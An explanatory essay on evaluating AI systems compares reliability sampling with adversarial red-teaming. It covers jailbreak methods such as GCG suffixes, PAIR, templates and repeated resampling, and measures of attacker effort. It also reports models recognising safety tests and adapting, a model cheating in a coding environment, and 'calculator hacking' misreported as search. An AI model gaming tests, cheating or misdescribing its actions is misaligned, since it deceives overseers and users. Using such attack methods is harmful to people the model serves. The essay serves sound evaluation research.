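Scores on *Humanity's First Exam* aren't the error rates that customers would experience, because its prompts aren't a sample of ordinary use. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel had failed it, which is somewhat like adversarial testing. However, 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting the prompts, and nobody revised the prompts to find those models' weaknesses.

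### What a clean sample rules out

The lender's 3,000 acceptable replies don't prove that the assistant never fails, but they do limit how often it can fail on questions of that kind. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of 3,000 independent questions without a failure is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

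$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The limit applies only to the distribution from which they drew the questions. If the lender starts offering mortgages and customers ask about those instead, the testers need a new sample.

The limit does not apply to prompts that an attacker chooses. Suppose a string of characters always makes the assistant forge documents, and one customer question in a billion contains it. The failure rate in ordinary use would be one in a billion, and a random sample of 3,000 questions would miss the string 99.9997% of the time. But anyone who knew the string would succeed every time. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found are similar, since no customer would type one by accident.

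Much larger samples have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then check the replacements for known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the results to forecast how common each kind will be after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later observed.

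Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Their sample also left out some kinds of use, including business accounts and conversations with attached files.

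OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI still considers adversarial testing necessary for rare but severe failures.

### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Adversarial testers often have trouble comparing success rates from attacks that had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison between GCG (the suffix search) and Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software picks each token. One of these settings is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

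In its original evaluation, Generation Exploitation drew eight replies to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if a judge found that reply harmful. For GCG, the evaluation ran the search for 500 steps and drew one reply using the final suffix. The paper reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

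The 89% is roughly the probability that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, and the 31% is the probability that a single reply does. With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed 98% of the time if the tries were independent. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures don't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the suffixes GCG produces during its 500 steps, so that both attacks get the same number of tries.

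They then tested whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to some that had almost never worked. Small chances add up over repeated tries, so a request that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 independent tries.

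A simple baseline for any new jailbreak is to send the plain request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 base prompts from JailbreakRadar to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. In the JailbreakRadar study, which allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Much of the apparent power of these jailbreaks may therefore have come from repetition.

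Many of these base prompts are mild, so the 83% doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help on 83% of the subjects. False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies, the rate for FAR.AI's judges, would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies 69% of the time if its errors were independent. The two scores also come from different judges, so the five-point gap between resampling and the best jailbreak may not be real. The result is most useful as a minimum standard. An attack that gets 50 tries should clearly beat 50 tries without it when the same judge scores both. A harder baseline, Best-of-N, randomly changes the prompt before each try.

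### Measuring the attacker's effort

Giving two attacks the same number of tries doesn't make the comparison fair if one attack takes far more computation per try. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other complies only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%. Security engineers would instead ask about the work factor, the amount of computation needed to break a system.

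Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, the cost is approximately

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A 300-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4.2 trillion operations, or 4.2 TFLOPs. One step of GCG on the same model takes far more, about 183 TFLOPs by the researchers' formula if the prompt and suffix together have 100 tokens, because the search has to calculate a gradient and then test 128 candidate suffixes.

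A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation it has used. To draw the curve, researchers run the attack for up to ten steps on many requests and record both figures after each step. A useful summary is the amount of computation at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

The table gives this amount in TFLOPs for the 200 requests from HarmBench. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the template attack picks from eight prewritten ways to disguise the request. A dash means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps.

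| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | – | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | – | – | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to break with GCG as the smaller one, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so the smaller ratio better describes how much protection the larger size gave. Extra safety training increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 with PAIR and templates, but it made the model easier to attack with GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Tulu 3 was hardest to break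 partway through its training, so developers who test only the final version could miss a loss of protection during the later stages.

These curves count computation but not the work of inventing the templates, and an attacker who copies a working jailbreak from social media needs almost no computation or effort. The published totals also seem to omit the judge, although the formula includes it. One reading by the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, more than the table lists for several complete attacks. The comparison covers only small models and ten steps, so a dash is not evidence that a longer attack would fail.

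### When to stop and what to keep

A reliability tester can decide before the test begins when to stop. The lender needs about 3,000 questions to rule out failure rates above 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above 0.01%. The testers should then finish the sample whatever happens, because the estimate will be too favourable if they stop as soon as the results look good.

Adversarial testers have no such number. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a search that ends when it has used up its prompts or has almost stopped covering new ground. The search must also find varied attacks across six categories of threat, because a program that only maximised successes could produce endless versions of one jailbreak. On gpt-oss-20b, the search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities,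 while human experts with the same number of queries found 12. It was still finding new ones after other automated methods had levelled off, so a method may stop finding vulnerabilities while the model still has many.

A single failure also matters more in adversarial testing than in reliability testing, where one wrong answer in 3,000 barely changes the estimate. A fake pay slip disproves the lender's belief that its assistant can't forge documents, and the lender can act on it without knowing how often the attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof". They argue that it can uncover problems nobody had thought to look for and that it needn't produce a rate. They criticize people who use a collection of such discoveries to rank systems.

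A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so even a test meant only to show that a failure is possible needs a careful record. The tester should save the exact prompt, model version, system prompt and settings, and run the attack several times. If the assistant forges the pay slip once in 200 attempts, a developer who tries the prompt five times will probably conclude that the report was wrong.

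Both kinds of results go out of date. Reliability estimates become less accurate when people start using a model differently, and Williams and colleagues found that using the most recent conversations reduced the resulting error. Adversarial results also go out of date because people react to them. The developer blocks a published attack, attackers change it, and someone invents a new technique after the test. A test from six months ago may make a system look weaker than it is now if the developer has since blocked the attacks, or stronger if new ones have appeared.

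Developers can reuse a successful attack as a regression test, which they repeat after each change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. These tests are easy to run and catch real mistakes, but their scores are a poor guide to anything else. OpenAI has a collection of "Challenging Prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the collection with simulated deployment on 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half after a new release. Simulated deployment correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the old prompts did in 7, about as often as a coin toss would.

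Thirteen cases are few, but the result is unsurprising. People collected the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, and a new model may fail on different ones. Simulated deployment also had difficulty with small changes. For GPT-5.4, it did better in only 11 of 20 categories than the assumption that nothing would change.

Publishing the test material also has different consequences. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the rest private so that future models couldn't train on them. A leak would spoil the test without hurting anyone. The lender's testers would help forgers by publishing a working attack, but if they keep it secret, nobody else can check their claim. They can still publish the number of tries, the attacker's access, the computation spent and how they judged success, so that readers can interpret the result without being able to repeat the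 attack.

### Models that recognise tests

Anyone who tests a model assumes that it will behave the same way afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses the problem of models that recognise tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

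Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real situations, where an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

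Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the models that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct purpose of the test raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong purpose lowered it. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between tests and real use, because the tasks in that comparison may also differ in difficulty. It suggests that a test result can be too high or too low, depending on what the model treats as the test's purpose.

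*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which a single sentence had a much larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 was put in a coding environment with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The line discloses both the benchmark and its subject, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's stated purpose matters most. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

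Reliability testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real conversations. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled almost all the conversations from traditional tests. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which also use files, websites and the results of tools. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools. At first, a program used to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the wrong one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model a copy of the code and records of past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

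Adversarial testers can't simply borrow ordinary conversations, since their prompts are meant to be unusual. A model may therefore recognise that it is being tested. How much this matters depends on the attack. A chat assistant that refuses a red teamer's request because it seems suspicious will probably refuse the same request from a real attacker. Recognition is a bigger problem with agents. If an agent doesn't send stolen data because the bank in the test is obviously fictional, the result may not hold for a real bank. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

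### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk from AI comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They found that red teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, what they tested, who carried them out and what happened to the results. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model without the public learning much about the model's safety.

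If the lender announces that experts attacked its assistant and found no serious problems, the claim is vague unless it comes with a threat model. It also doesn't show how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, because the experts didn't test a random sample of that use.

An existence proof, meaning a single working attack, partly answers the criticism because it gives the developer something to fix, however vague the red team's original purpose was. This defence works only when the developer acts on the finding, and it doesn't cover a red team that found nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They cite Feffer and colleagues on risks such as stereotyping, where people disagree about what counts as harm, and argue that a success rate means little until the testers have defined success.

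Standardised searches and measures of effort address the vagueness more directly. A report that an attack succeeded on half of a fixed set of requests using 40 TFLOPs of compute is much harder to use as empty reassurance than a statement that experts were involved. The result can still mislead if the tester picks a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke defences whose inventors had published precise, nearly perfect scores.

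OpenAI can check its forecasts against what happens after release. It fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, then published its errors, including the forecast that was 21 times too low. Adversarial testing has no equally direct check, since successful attackers rarely report what they did. Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts on OpenAI's private data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still informative.

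Others think the main problem is what testers are allowed to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before its release aren't enough. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It tests models for dangerous behaviour, so it would benefit from this, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on who does the testing.

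In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a trial of this approach with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months and follow models through training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would give readers some of the information that Feffer and colleagues found missing. The team will study whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, but not how easily a customer could talk a model into forging a document.
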